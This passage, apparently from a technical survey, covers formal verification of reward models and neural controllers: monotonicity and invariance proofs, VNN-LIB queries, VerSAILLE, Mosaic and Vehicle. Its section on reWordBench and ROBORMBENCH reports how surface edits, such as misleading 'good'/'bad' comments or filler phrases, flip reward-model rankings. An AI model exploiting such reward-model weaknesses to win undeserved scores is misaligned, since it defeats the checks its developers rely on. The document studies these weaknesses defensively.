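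A reward model that gives every crossing a score of 0.5 satisfies the first three properties and violates only the preference. The preference is easy to confuse with the weaker requirement that a lawful crossing score higher than an unlawful one at the same speed. The score w − v/10 meets this weaker requirement, because at any given speed a lawful crossing scores 1 point more than an unlawful one. But it violates the preference in the table, because a lawful crossing at 20 m/s scores −1, while an unlawful crossing at 1 m/s scores −0.1.

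We can prove the strong preference by finding a number c₀ such that every lawful crossing scores above c₀ and no unlawful crossing does. This is practical because it splits the preference into two conditions that each concern a single input. If the preference holds and the features have closed, bounded ranges, the highest score of any unlawful crossing can serve as c₀. The weaker version, which compares only crossings at the same speed, cannot in general be split this way because the dividing score may change with the speed.

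Exact invariance is often too strict a requirement for a trained network, so we might allow the score to change by at most ε. This guarantees that two outputs keep their ranking only if their scores differ by more than 2ε, since one score may fall by ε while the other rises by ε. The total allowed change depends on whether ε applies to each edit or to all edits together. If each of ten harmless edits may move the score by 0.02, the ten together may move it by 0.2.

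### Putting the network into the formula twice

Refuting monotonicity takes a pair of inputs, one of which should score at least as high as the other but doesn't. *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification* defines a k-safety property as one whose violation can be demonstrated by k finite runs of a program, and the 2025 extended version gives monotonicity as an example with k = 2.

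The usual way to check a 2-safety property is to place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) calls this a product network. A pair of inputs to R is a single input to the product, so an ordinary network verifier can check the property.

Verifiers commonly take the property in VNN-LIB format and the network in ONNX format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed a single network with one input and one output. Users therefore merged the two copies of the network into one ONNX file. This prevented verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies, and the merged file was not the one that would run in the finished system.

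Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a version that allows several networks in one query. Suppose a small reward model R takes two features, a and b. The question whether R ever falls as a rises then looks like this, apart from the version line and the range of each feature:

```
(declare-network R
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network Rcopy
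  (equal-to R)
  (declare-input X2 real [2])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] X2[0]))
(assert (== X[1] X2[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] Y2[0]))
```

X contains a and b for the first copy, and X2 contains them for the second. The `equal-to` line declares that both names refer to the same file, so the verifier can reuse its results. The assertions describe a counterexample, in which a is no higher in the first copy than in the second and b is the same in both, but the first copy's score is higher. If no inputs satisfy all the assertions, the property holds.

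The type `real` lets the verifier treat the network as a function on the real numbers, although computers run it with rounded numbers. VNN-LIB formulas have no quantifiers. Monotonicity doesn't need them, because the verifier searches for a pair of inputs that violates it. But a single query cannot express "for every unlawful crossing, some lawful crossing scores higher", because this property mixes "for all" with "there exists".

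A verifier may support version 2.0 without accepting queries that involve several networks. Adoption has been quick, though. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 specification and that the tools could handle most of them. One benchmark includes monotonicity checks on networks that estimate the size of database results or choose the quality of a video stream.

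### A small proof

Let a measure how smoothly the car stops and b how slippery the road is, both from 0 to 1. The reward model is

R(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a − 2b),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. We want to prove that R never falls as a rises. The minus sign makes this doubtful at first sight, because the second term pulls the score down as a grows.

A quick method computes an interval for each part of the network. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Since a − 2b lies between −2 and 1, the second ReLU also lies between 0 and 1. Their difference R therefore lies between −1 and 1. For two copies with a ≤ a′, the difference R(a′, b) − R(a, b) is at least −1 − 1 = −2. We need it to be at least 0, so the bound is inconclusive.

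The bound is so loose because the method treats the parts as independent. For R to equal 1, the first ReLU would have to be 1. That happens only at a = 1 and b = 0, where the second ReLU is also 1. The method also ignores that both copies receive the same b.

Splitting on the signs of the two ReLU inputs restores these connections.

| Case | R(a, b) | Slope as a rises |
|---|---|---|
| a < b | 0 | 0 |
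| b ≤ a < 2b | a − b | 1 |
| a ≥ 2b | (a − b) − (a − 2b) = b | 0 |

The fourth combination, with a − b negative and a − 2b positive, would have slope −1, but it cannot occur because it requires 2b < a < b and b is not negative. As a increases with b fixed, R therefore stays at 0, then increases, then levels off. It has no jumps where the cases meet, so it never decreases.

A verifier working on two copies checks pairs of cases. For example, if a is in the second case and a′ in the third, the difference between the scores is b − (a − b) = 2b − a, which is positive because a < 2b. Similar calculations work for the other possible pairs.

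The proof depends on the range of the features. Suppose another engineer rescales both features to run from −1 to 1, a common step before training, and reuses the network and the certificate. At b = −0.5, raising a from −1 to −0.5 lowers the score from 0 to −0.5, because the fourth case has become possible. The network and the formula R(a, b) ≤ R(a′, b) are unchanged, but the features are on a different scale. A certificate should state the range and units of every feature.

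### How far this scales

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ sign patterns, and two copies of it have up to 2²ⁿ. Verifiers avoid checking most of these patterns by computing tighter bounds than the intervals above and splitting into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, does this on graphics processors.

Some networks of modest size are still hard to verify. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust. In preparatory runs, α,β-CROWN failed to answer 2,994 of 60,000 questions about them within 1,000 seconds each. These questions covered small changes to a single image, whereas monotonicity of a reward model must hold for every pair of inputs in the whole range.

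Restricting the network can make the proof easier. *Neural Networks in Imandra* (2022) reports a proof that fully connected networks of any size with positive weights are monotone on positive inputs. But requiring positive weights excludes many monotone networks, including the small reward model, which subtracts the output of its second ReLU.

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) splits a deep network into two-layer blocks and proves that each block is monotone, which makes the whole network monotone. A monotone network can still fail this check. If two consecutive blocks each turn z into −z, the final output rises with the input, but each block's output falls as its own input rises. The method therefore trains the network so that every block passes.

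If the features can take only finitely many values, a program can check every pair of inputs without reasoning about slopes. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) does this for a rule-based score of how feasible an attack on an AI system is. The search looks for a pair of settings where the one with stronger security controls gets the higher score. The same search would work for a learned reward model with a few yes-or-no features.

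### Why language-model rewards are tested instead

Many reward models are language models that read a prompt and a response and return a score. Developers test them on examples but don't prove properties such as monotonicity or invariance, partly because the models are so large. The ten reward models in the first test described below have from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The 2026 competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the properties to be verified concern only changes to particular images. It also includes vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, but these have only two or three layers, and their proposers simplified them to make verification manageable.

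Similar inputs are also harder to describe for text than for images. A small change to every pixel usually leaves a picture looking the same, so a small range around each pixel value gives a reasonable set of similar pictures. Text has no equivalent range, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a good paraphrase may change every word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text), there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, too many to check individually. One can, however, check a short list of alternatives exhaustively. If a response has ten words and each has three acceptable options, including the original, there are 59,049 versions. Scoring them all shows whether the property holds across those versions, but not whether it holds for other responses.

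The competition's safeNLP benchmark is a current example of verification applied to language. A language model turns medical questions, or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, into lists of 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden units then classifies. For each question, the task is to check whether the network assigns the same class to every point in the smallest box around several paraphrases. A proof covers infinitely many points, but some of them may correspond to no sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

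Some concepts cannot be written as a formula over the inputs. For the car, Good(x) could be w = 1, but nobody can write a formula over tokens that is true exactly of honest answers. Xie and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for stop signs, since a formula over pixels would have to cover every position, shape and colour. They replace the formula with a second network, called a specification network. The property becomes "if the specification network detects a stop sign, the controller must slow the car down", which a verifier can check using both networks.

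For honesty, the second network would be a classifier, and a proof would show only that the reward model's scores agree with the classifier's. If both networks were trained on ratings from people who mistook confidence for honesty, the reward model could pass while giving higher scores to confident falsehoods. Xie and colleagues recommend training the second network on different data, preferably with a different architecture, which makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

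There seem to be few direct attempts to verify reward models formally. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) uses the theorem prover Lean 4 to prove that reward models learned in a specified way have complete and transitive preferences. Preferences are complete if the model can compare any two outputs, and transitive if ranking A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C means ranking A at least as high as C. However, any model that gives each output a single number has both properties, because numbers are ordered this way. This includes a model that scores every lie above every true answer. The result is more informative for models that compare two outputs directly, since those can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

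### What tests of invariance have found

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of language-model reward models, *reWordBench*. They started from RewardBench, an established test that gives a better and a worse response to each prompt and checks whether the reward model scores the better one higher. They edited the texts in 28 ways that should not change the ranking, then retested ten leading reward models.

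They compared rankings because an edit can legitimately change a score. Quotation marks around a response, for example, may make its style worse. If both responses get the same quotation marks, though, the better one should still win. The property is

R(x, y₁) > R(x, y₂) if and only if R(x̃, ỹ₁) > R(x̃, ỹ₂),

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and the tilde marks the edited versions. It involves four scores, so a proof would need four copies of the network. A test needs only the four numbers.

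The table gives some of the larger effects. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Edit | Reward model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 83% | 68% |
| Replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 59% |
| Swap the formats of the right and wrong answers to a maths problem | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95% | 73% |
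| Add the comment "bad" to each line of the correct program and "good" to the wrong one | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% |
| Append empty phrases such as "and true is true" | QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 71% | 83% |

The maths result arises because the right answer in RewardBench always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading, so a model can score well by recognising the format. Some edits did little harm. Random typing errors, for instance, lowered the score of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table by at most 4 percentage points.

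In the last row, accuracy rose, but the model still broke the invariance property because empty phrases changed its ranking for at least one pair in eight. A change in accuracy can also hide violations, because rankings that flip from right to wrong cancel those that flip from wrong to right. Unchanged accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of invariance than it appears, and counting all flipped rankings would test the formula more directly.

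A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked them only on a small scale, so some lost rankings may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. The ten models led the RewardBench ranking in December 2024, so the figures are nearly two years old. *Reward Auditor* (2025) has since proposed a similar set of edits for auditing reward models, including odd spacing around punctuation and meaningless usernames.

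*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models for robots, which are closer to the car. The models are given a recording of a robot and a goal, such as putting a radish in a pink bowl, and rate the robot's progress from 1 to 5. The test has 2,390 recordings and 21,673 paraphrases, and it keeps the recording fixed while changing only the wording of the goal. It counts a contradiction if a recording gets a 1 or 2 (failure) with one wording and a 4 or 5 (success) with another. This table gives the share of recordings with a contradiction.

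| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action reworded as result, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |

A paraphrase entered the test only if three language models all accepted it. In a sample of 210 candidates, all three accepted 169, and human annotators objected to only one of these. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that roughly 5% of recordings, which have about nine paraphrases each, have at least one faulty paraphrase. Faulty paraphrases could therefore explain a contradiction rate of 3.4%, but could hardly explain one of 30%.

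RoboReward-8B, the only model in the table built specifically to score robots, is also much smaller than many general-purpose models. But a larger model isn't necessarily more consistent, since the largest of three versions of the open model Qwen3-VL had the most contradictions in the synonym test. When Jeung and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several recordings, models with fewer contradictions picked better recordings, even when the models' average errors were similar.

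Training can target invariance directly. Wu and colleagues added a penalty to the usual loss,

α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²,

where ỹ is a paraphrase of the response y and α sets the strength of the penalty. On difficult chat prompts, the loss of accuracy under all the edits fell from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. The improvement extended to edits that the model had not met in training. Oddly, it was tiny for paraphrases of these same prompts, where the loss fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points. When the retrained model chose the best of 64 responses or selected training data for a language model, a language-model judge preferred the results to those of a conventionally trained reward model in up to 59% of cases.

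The penalty alone would favour a model that gives every response the same score, so the rest of the training loss has to preserve the preferences. It did so only partly. On safety prompts, edits lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 9.2 before retraining, but its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.9% on the original texts and from 75.3% to 73.1% on the edited texts.

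## Proving a neural controller safe with a theorem prover and a network verifier

A controller can be unsafe even when the reward model is correct, so the controller needs its own proof. The dL proof for the stop-line car covers a controller written as a short program. If the network that scores braking, coasting and accelerating replaces that program, the proof no longer applies, because the network may choose actions that the program would never choose.

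### Why neither tool is enough

It is hard to write the network into an interactive theorem prover and extend the proof to cover it. The largest network that anyone has verified entirely inside such a prover has a few hundred neurons, according to *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues). *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) says that merely writing down a realistic network may crash the prover. The proof also does not divide into manageable parts. People usually verify a program one function at a time, by stating what each function does and building on those statements, but nobody can state what a single layer of a trained network does.

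A network verifier has the opposite weakness. It can prove that braking scores highest at every distance and speed in some range, but this result covers only one decision and doesn't show where the car will stop, which also depends on the car's physics.

Reachability tools analyze the network together with the physics. They start from a set of possible states, compute a set that is certain to contain every state one step later, and repeat. Each step overestimates the possible states, so the set may eventually include crash states that the real system never reaches. The guarantee also covers only a fixed number of steps.

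In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer tried four such tools on a car that follows another car. They ran each tool in several configurations, on only 0.009% of the states of interest. One tool succeeded, taking 711 seconds to prove the car safe for 0.1 seconds, a single control interval.

### Dividing the proof at the network

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S the ordinary software around it and W a model of the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the system, they look for a condition ψ on the network alone such that

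ψ(N) and ∀f (ψ(f) → Φ(W(S(f)))).

The first part is the claim that this particular network satisfies ψ. It is suitable for a network verifier because it contains no physics and no repetition. The second part is the claim that the system is safe with any function f that satisfies ψ. A theorem prover can handle this claim, including an induction over any number of decisions, because it contains no weights.

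For the stop-line car, ψ requires braking to score highest whenever the braking rule applies and the car can still stop in time. A weaker condition based on the obvious braking rule would make the second part false, because a car starting 21 m away at 10 m/s would cross the line. A stronger condition, such as "always brake", would make the proof easy, but a car that met it would be useless.

If developers retrain the network, they only need to check ψ(N) again, but if they fit weaker brakes, they need a new physics proof and probably a new ψ. The division also limits what can be shown in the theorem prover, because ψ is its only assumption about the network. A proof that the car eventually reaches the line would need a further condition, for instance that the network accelerates when the car is stopped far from the line.

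### VerSAILLE, step by step

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer call their method VerSAILLE. It derives ψ from an existing dL proof.

Verification starts with a control envelope, a dL program that allows a range of safe choices without selecting one. The program *ctrl* for the stop-line car is an envelope, and its proof supplies the invariant that the stopping point lies at or before the line. Engineers don't have to write their own envelope, since the literature contains proved ones for systems such as aircraft.

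In the second step, a technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula about a single decision, the controller monitor. The monitor relates the state before the decision to the chosen acceleration a⁺. For the stop-line car, leaving aside a car at rest, it is

a⁺ = −B ∨ (−B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A ∧ x + v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv) ≤ s).

The formula contains no loop and no differential equation. Whenever it is true, at least one execution of *ctrl* sets a to a⁺.

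The third step checks the network against the condition

invariant → monitor

for all positions and speeds, where a⁺ is the acceleration that the network's highest-scoring action produces. At 10 m/s and 12 m from the line, the invariant holds because the car needs 10 m to stop. The braking rule applies because 17.35 m is more than 12 m, so only a⁺ = −5 satisfies the monitor. At 8 m the invariant is false, so the network may do anything. This is harmless because a car that starts safely and satisfies the monitor at every decision never gets into that state. The verifier searches for a state in which the invariant is true and the monitor false.

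The fourth step carries the result back into dL. Teuber and colleagues represent the network by a dL program called its nondeterministic mirror. The mirror assigns an arbitrary value to a and then tests whether this value is the network's output. Only the network's actual choice passes the test, so the mirror and the network behave identically. Nobody has to analyse the mirror in a theorem prover. Its purpose is to express the desired claim in dL:

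safe start → [(mirror; env)\*] x ≤ s.

Their theorem states that this formula is valid if a sound verifier reports that no counterexample exists. The proof is by induction on the number of rounds. The invariant holds at the start. If it holds before a decision, the network's choice satisfies the monitor, so *ctrl* could have made the same choice. The envelope's proof then shows that the invariant still holds after the round. Every run of the car with the network is therefore also a possible run of the envelope, so the guarantee holds for drives of any length.

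The theorem applies to networks with most common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, although the accompanying software, N3V, only handles ReLU networks.

Developers train networks on a limited range of inputs, so VerSAILLE lets them add a test to the physics model requiring every value to stay within its range. This makes the claim weaker than it looks, because in dL, [p]φ covers only executions that pass every test. If the range stops at 20 m/s and the car reaches 21 m/s, the proof no longer covers the car.

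### Polynomial conditions and Mosaic

The monitor for the stop-line car contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints in a fixed arrangement. Teuber and colleagues developed a procedure called Mosaic to overcome this limitation.

Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight lines. With B = 5, the braking distance is v²/10, and for speeds from 8 to 12 m/s it lies between 2v − 10 and 2v − 9.6. Using the upper line in the braking rule makes the rule linear and slightly stricter. At 10 m/s it requires braking below 17.75 m instead of 17.35 m. A network that passes the stricter test also satisfies the original condition. A network that coasts at 17.5 m at that speed fails the stricter test without violating the original condition, so this counterexample is spurious.

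More lines would make spurious counterexamples rarer but would not eliminate them. Mosaic eliminates them by using the fact that every input to a ReLU network lies in a region where no ReLU switches between its two cases. Within that region, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so an arithmetic solver can substitute this function for the network and test the original condition, including v², on the entire region.

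For the car, the solver's formula has only two variables, distance and speed, however many neurons the network has. A direct encoding would add a variable for every neuron, and the solver's worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. If the region contains a real violation, Mosaic reports it; otherwise it continues the search. Teuber and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends with the correct answer, though it may take a long time.

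The conditions can also have a complicated logical structure. To handle this, Mosaic divides the input space into regions that do not overlap and sends the verifier one query for each, so the verifier never explores the same inputs twice. In an aircraft case study, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while the obvious way of rewriting the condition could have produced up to 39 trillion.

### What the method found in cars, aircraft and an airship

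In the car-following study, the car in front drives at a constant speed and the network must keep the car behind from hitting it. Teuber and colleagues trained one network with two layers of 64 ReLUs and another with four such layers. The checks took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network was unsafe and made wrong decisions on about 3% of its inputs. They used the regions that N3V reported to find a starting state from which the car crashes.

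The aircraft networks come from earlier research on a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Each previous advisory has its own network, with six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs (270 in total). Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from a published dL proof and considered encounters with another aircraft in level flight.

Two of the eight networks checked were safe, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". Verifying each of these took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. Listing all the regions took roughly four to five and a half hours per network, but the first counterexample sometimes appeared within minutes. In one counterexample, a network advises a descent just after advising a climb, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

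The linear approximation alone was not enough for the "do not climb" network, because it produced spurious counterexamples that only the arithmetic solver could rule out. "Safe" has a narrow meaning here, since the analysis ignores the advisory "clear of conflict" and would miss a network that wrongly indicates that there is no danger. Even the two safe networks have counterexamples when the other aircraft may climb or descend.

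In a third study, they trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well in tests but was provably unsafe in large parts of the input space, because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts. The tests drew gusts at random, so they rarely included these.

### The embedding gap

The stop-line condition is in metres and metres per second, but a network usually receives rescaled numbers without units. Daggitt and colleagues describe the conversion with an embedding function, which turns physical quantities into network inputs, and an unembedding function, which turns network outputs back into physical quantities. The safety proof covers the network and both functions, but the verifier checks only the network. Someone therefore has to prove that the verifier's condition on unitless numbers implies the physical condition. Theorem provers and network verifiers are both poorly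 suited to this proof, and Daggitt and colleagues call the missing link between the two conditions the embedding gap.

Their example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The road extends 3 m to each side of its centre. In each time step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the sensor misreads the car's sideways position by at most 0.25 m. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The car never leaves the road if the network satisfies

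|x| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |y| ≤ 3.25 → |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The numbers follow from the model. A car on the road has a true position of at most 3 m, so its readings are at most 3.25 m. If the car keeps moving as it did in the last step, then according to the readings its next position is 2x − y, the current position plus the last change. The controller's output is added to this. The true position can differ from the result by 2 × 0.25 m because of the error in x, 0.25 m because of the error in y, and 1 m because of the wind, which is 1.75 m in total. If the result is at most 1.25 m, the true position is therefore at most 3 m. By induction, a car that starts at rest in the centre with no wind stays on the road forever.

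The network, however, receives inputs scaled from [−4, 4] to [0, 1]. If x₀ and x₁ are the scaled readings, then x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4. The limits ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and 2x − y becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. With c as the network's output, the verifier has to show that no inputs within these limits satisfy either

16x₀ − 8x₁ + c ≤ 2.75 or 16x₀ − 8x₁ + c ≥ 5.25.

Hardly anyone could recognise a road in these inequalities or notice a wrong digit.

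Suppose an engineer forgets the scaling and gives the verifier the condition in metres. In the centre of the road, both scaled readings are 0.5, so the verifier requires |c + 0.5| < 1.25. A network that outputs −1.5 there passes, although it violates the correct condition, |c| < 1.25. The car can then leave the road even though both proofs are correct, because they are about different conditions. For example, suppose both readings are 0 m, but the car was actually at 0.25 m and then −0.25 m. Without any steering or change in the wind, it would next be at −0.75 m. The network's output and an unlucky change in the wind move it another 2.5 m, to −3.25 m.

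### One specification, three translations

Without a common language, developers have to write the condition three times, for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, and judge informally whether the versions agree. Daggitt and colleagues built Vehicle, a specification language and compiler, to avoid this. The user writes the condition once, in physical units, together with the scaling, and Vehicle produces a version for each tool.

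For training, it produces a loss, using one of several differentiable logics.

For verification, Vehicle rewrites the condition in terms of the network's inputs and outputs and produces queries such as the two inequalities above. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into physical units, so the engineer sees positions in metres. The original version used the Marabou verifier, which accepts only linear constraints. Vehicle rejects unsuitable specifications and reports which part caused the problem.

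Vehicle produces a file for the theorem prover, Agda, that declares the network as an unknown function and states the verified condition as a fact about it. The file stays small because it does not contain the network's weights. But the stated fact may no longer be true if someone retrains the network, so Vehicle stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. When Agda rechecks the proof, Vehicle compares the stored hash with the current file's hash, and the proof fails if the file has changed. Comparing hashes takes much less time than running the verifier again.

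### Four theorem provers and a medical device

Vehicle originally supported only Agda, which has no standard library for real numbers or differential equations. The 2026 extension by Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues adds Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and the industrial prover Imandra. They proved the crosswind car safe in all four, so the approach does not depend on one prover's logic.

Some theorem provers separate Booleans, which they can compute, from propositions, which need a proof. The specification language hides this distinction, so the export has to handle it. "x ≤ 0" can be either, but "the network's output is at least x for every x" can only be a proposition, because the prover cannot run the network, let alone on infinitely many inputs. The export must therefore translate "not" into different operations depending on what it negates, and Vehicle's type checker determines which one to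 use in each place.

The four versions also differ in how they protect the proof. In Agda, Rocq and Imandra, the network's condition enters as an axiom or something equivalent. In Isabelle it is an explicit assumption, so every theorem that depends on it visibly includes it. However, only the Agda and Rocq versions are connected to the stored verification results. In Isabelle or Imandra, someone has to check that the network on disk is still the verified one.

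The main case study is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network reads the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and it outputs a dose. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit, however many doses the device gives. After a dose D, the added concentration at time t is

D · kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

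where V is the volume of blood and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls.

Daggitt and colleagues require the time between doses to be at least the time to the peak. When a new dose arrives, the contributions of all earlier doses are therefore no longer rising. From then on, the total is at most the current concentration plus the new dose's peak. This gives ψ:

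current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ safe limit.

If the network always satisfies ψ, an induction on the number of doses proves the device safe. The proof in Rocq takes about 1,200 lines.

The exponentials are a problem for the network verifier. With the sample values kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5, the peak is about 0.323 · D/V, but the exact factor has infinitely many digits. Vehicle therefore uses bounds on the exponentials that slightly overestimate the peak, and Rocq proves that the bounds are correct. With these numbers filled in, ψ is linear. The network, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, was trained with Vehicle's loss, and Marabou confirmed that it satisfies ψ.

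According to Daggitt and colleagues, this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely. The proof is still far from a clinical guarantee. The model treats the body as a single container of blood, and the training data are simulated. The Rocq proof works for any positive, unequal rates, but Marabou checks the network only for particular values, so it must check the network again for a patient with different rates. The conditions on the network require only that doses are not negative and not too large, so a network that never gives the drug would satisfy them.

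### What the two methods ask people to trust

| Question | VerSAILLE | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Where does ψ come from? | ModelPlex derives it from a proved envelope | A person writes it and proves that it is sufficient |
| Which conditions can the connected verifier check? | Polynomial | Linear |
| What connects the two proofs? | A theorem proved on paper, which people apply by hand | The Vehicle compiler |
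| Which tool's answer about the network must be right? | N3V and the solvers it calls | Marabou |

Daggitt and colleagues criticise VerSAILLE because no machine checks that its two proofs fit together. The theorem is general and has to be proved only once, so the greater risk is in applying it. An engineer could swap two inputs or forget the scaling, and neither tool would detect the mistake.

Vehicle reduces this risk, but its own compiler must also work correctly. Its developers have used Agda to prove the translations into losses and verifier queries correct. They give only a pen-and-paper proof for the export to theorem provers, and it assumes that the type checker and other parts of the compiler are sound. VerSAILLE has an advantage in choosing ψ, because ModelPlex derives a condition that is correct by construction. Vehicle can also express polynomial conditions, but the existing polynomial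 verifiers do not yet support the current version of VNN-LIB, the format Vehicle needs to communicate with them.

Both methods accept the network verifier's answer without a checked proof. In Vehicle, if Marabou wrongly reported that a property holds, the theorem prover would take that property as an axiom and could validly derive false conclusions from it. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, notes that even verifiers with complete search methods have had programming errors and imprecise arithmetic, which attackers could exploit.

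Verifying a whole verifier is hardly feasible, but a verifier can produce a certificate that a much simpler program checks. Marabou's certificate follows the tree of cases that its search went through. In each case the constraints are linear, and the Farkas lemma provides a short proof that they have no solution. For example, the constraints p ≥ 3, q ≥ 1 and p + 2q ≤ 4 have no solution because adding the first to twice the second gives p + 2q ≥ 5, which contradicts the third. The certificate only has to list the multipliers 1, 2 and 1, which can be checked with a few additions even if finding them took a long search.

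The first checker for these certificates was an unverified C++ program. Researchers then wrote one in Imandra, which uses exact arithmetic and allowed them to prove the checker correct. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. Vehicle does not use this checker yet, so its theorems still depend on Marabou being correct.

### What current verifiers can handle

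The large image classifiers in the 2026 competition are a poor guide to what verifiers can do for controllers, because a safety proof must cover every state, not just small changes to particular inputs. Teuber and colleagues note that verifiers that check small changes can sometimes handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, while other contemporary work on properties of the whole input space had handled about 100. The aircraft networks were the largest they had verified themselves.

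The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, accepts more than networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that it can bound any function built from supported operations, including nonlinear ones. It aims to prove that F is positive for all inputs in a box. We could state the stop-line condition in this form. Let d be the distance to the line and m the braking score minus the higher of the other two scores. Then F is the largest of

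v²/10 − d, d − (v²/10 + 0.7v + 0.35) and m.

F is positive if the car can no longer stop in time, if it has more room than the braking rule requires, or if braking scores highest. Since F must be strictly positive, the network has to brake even when the car has exactly as much room as the rule requires.

The verifier computes a linear lower bound for F and splits any box where the bound is inconclusive. Splitting helps because straight lines fit a short piece of a curve better than a long one. The lines that bound v²/10 above and below are 0.4 m apart for speeds from 8 to 12 m/s, but only 0.1 m apart on each half if the range is split at 10 m/s. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of boxes at once.

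α,β-CROWN can also support claims about unlimited time if the user supplies a suitable certificate. One kind is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the number falls at every step, the system is stable around the target. The verifier checks a single step, with the physics included in F, and a mathematical theorem does the rest. A small region around the target needs separate treatment, because there the decrease shrinks towards zero.

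Unlike Mosaic, α,β-CROWN can return "unknown", which means its bounds were too loose or it ran out of time. This result is not evidence for or against the network.

### What to do when the check fails

If the verifier reports a counterexample, the engineer should first convert it into physical units and simulate what happens next. A violation of ψ does not always lead to a crash, because ψ may be stricter than necessary. For example, a network that coasts at 10 m/s and 16 m from the line violates the braking rule, but the car can still stop in time. In that case, the engineer can prove a more permissive envelope and derive a new ψ from it instead of retraining the network.

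If the network is at fault, the counterexamples show where it needs more training. Teuber and colleagues retrained the larger car-following network this way, starting about 13% of the new training runs in the regions where it had failed. They checked the result and repeated the process once. After that, the network failed only at distances below 0.08, on a scale that runs to 100. The whole network needs checking after each round, because training that corrects one region can spoil another, but the proof about the physics stays the same.

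Li and colleagues describe two ways to build verification into training. One alternates between searching for counterexamples and training on them. The other trains the network to improve the verifier's bounds, which favours networks that are easy to verify as well as safe.

More training may not be worthwhile when the faulty region is small. Teuber and colleagues suggest an emergency braking controller for the distances below 0.08. The same fix could work for the stop-line car. Its monitor always accepts full braking, so the safety proof still holds if software reliably recognises the faulty region and overrides the network with full braking there. The override can also cover regions where the verifier returned "unknown", though this causes some unnecessary braking.

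## Joining proofs made in different logics

Software that overrides a faulty network with full braking needs its own proof. If the software is written in Java, an engineer could use KeY, a theorem prover for Java dynamic logic. KeY can reason about Java's integers and memory but not about differential equations. KeYmaera X can handle the equations, but all its variables are real numbers and it cannot read Java. Each tool can prove something about its half of the system, but neither can state that the car never crosses the line, because that depends on the software and the car's motion alternating repeatedly.

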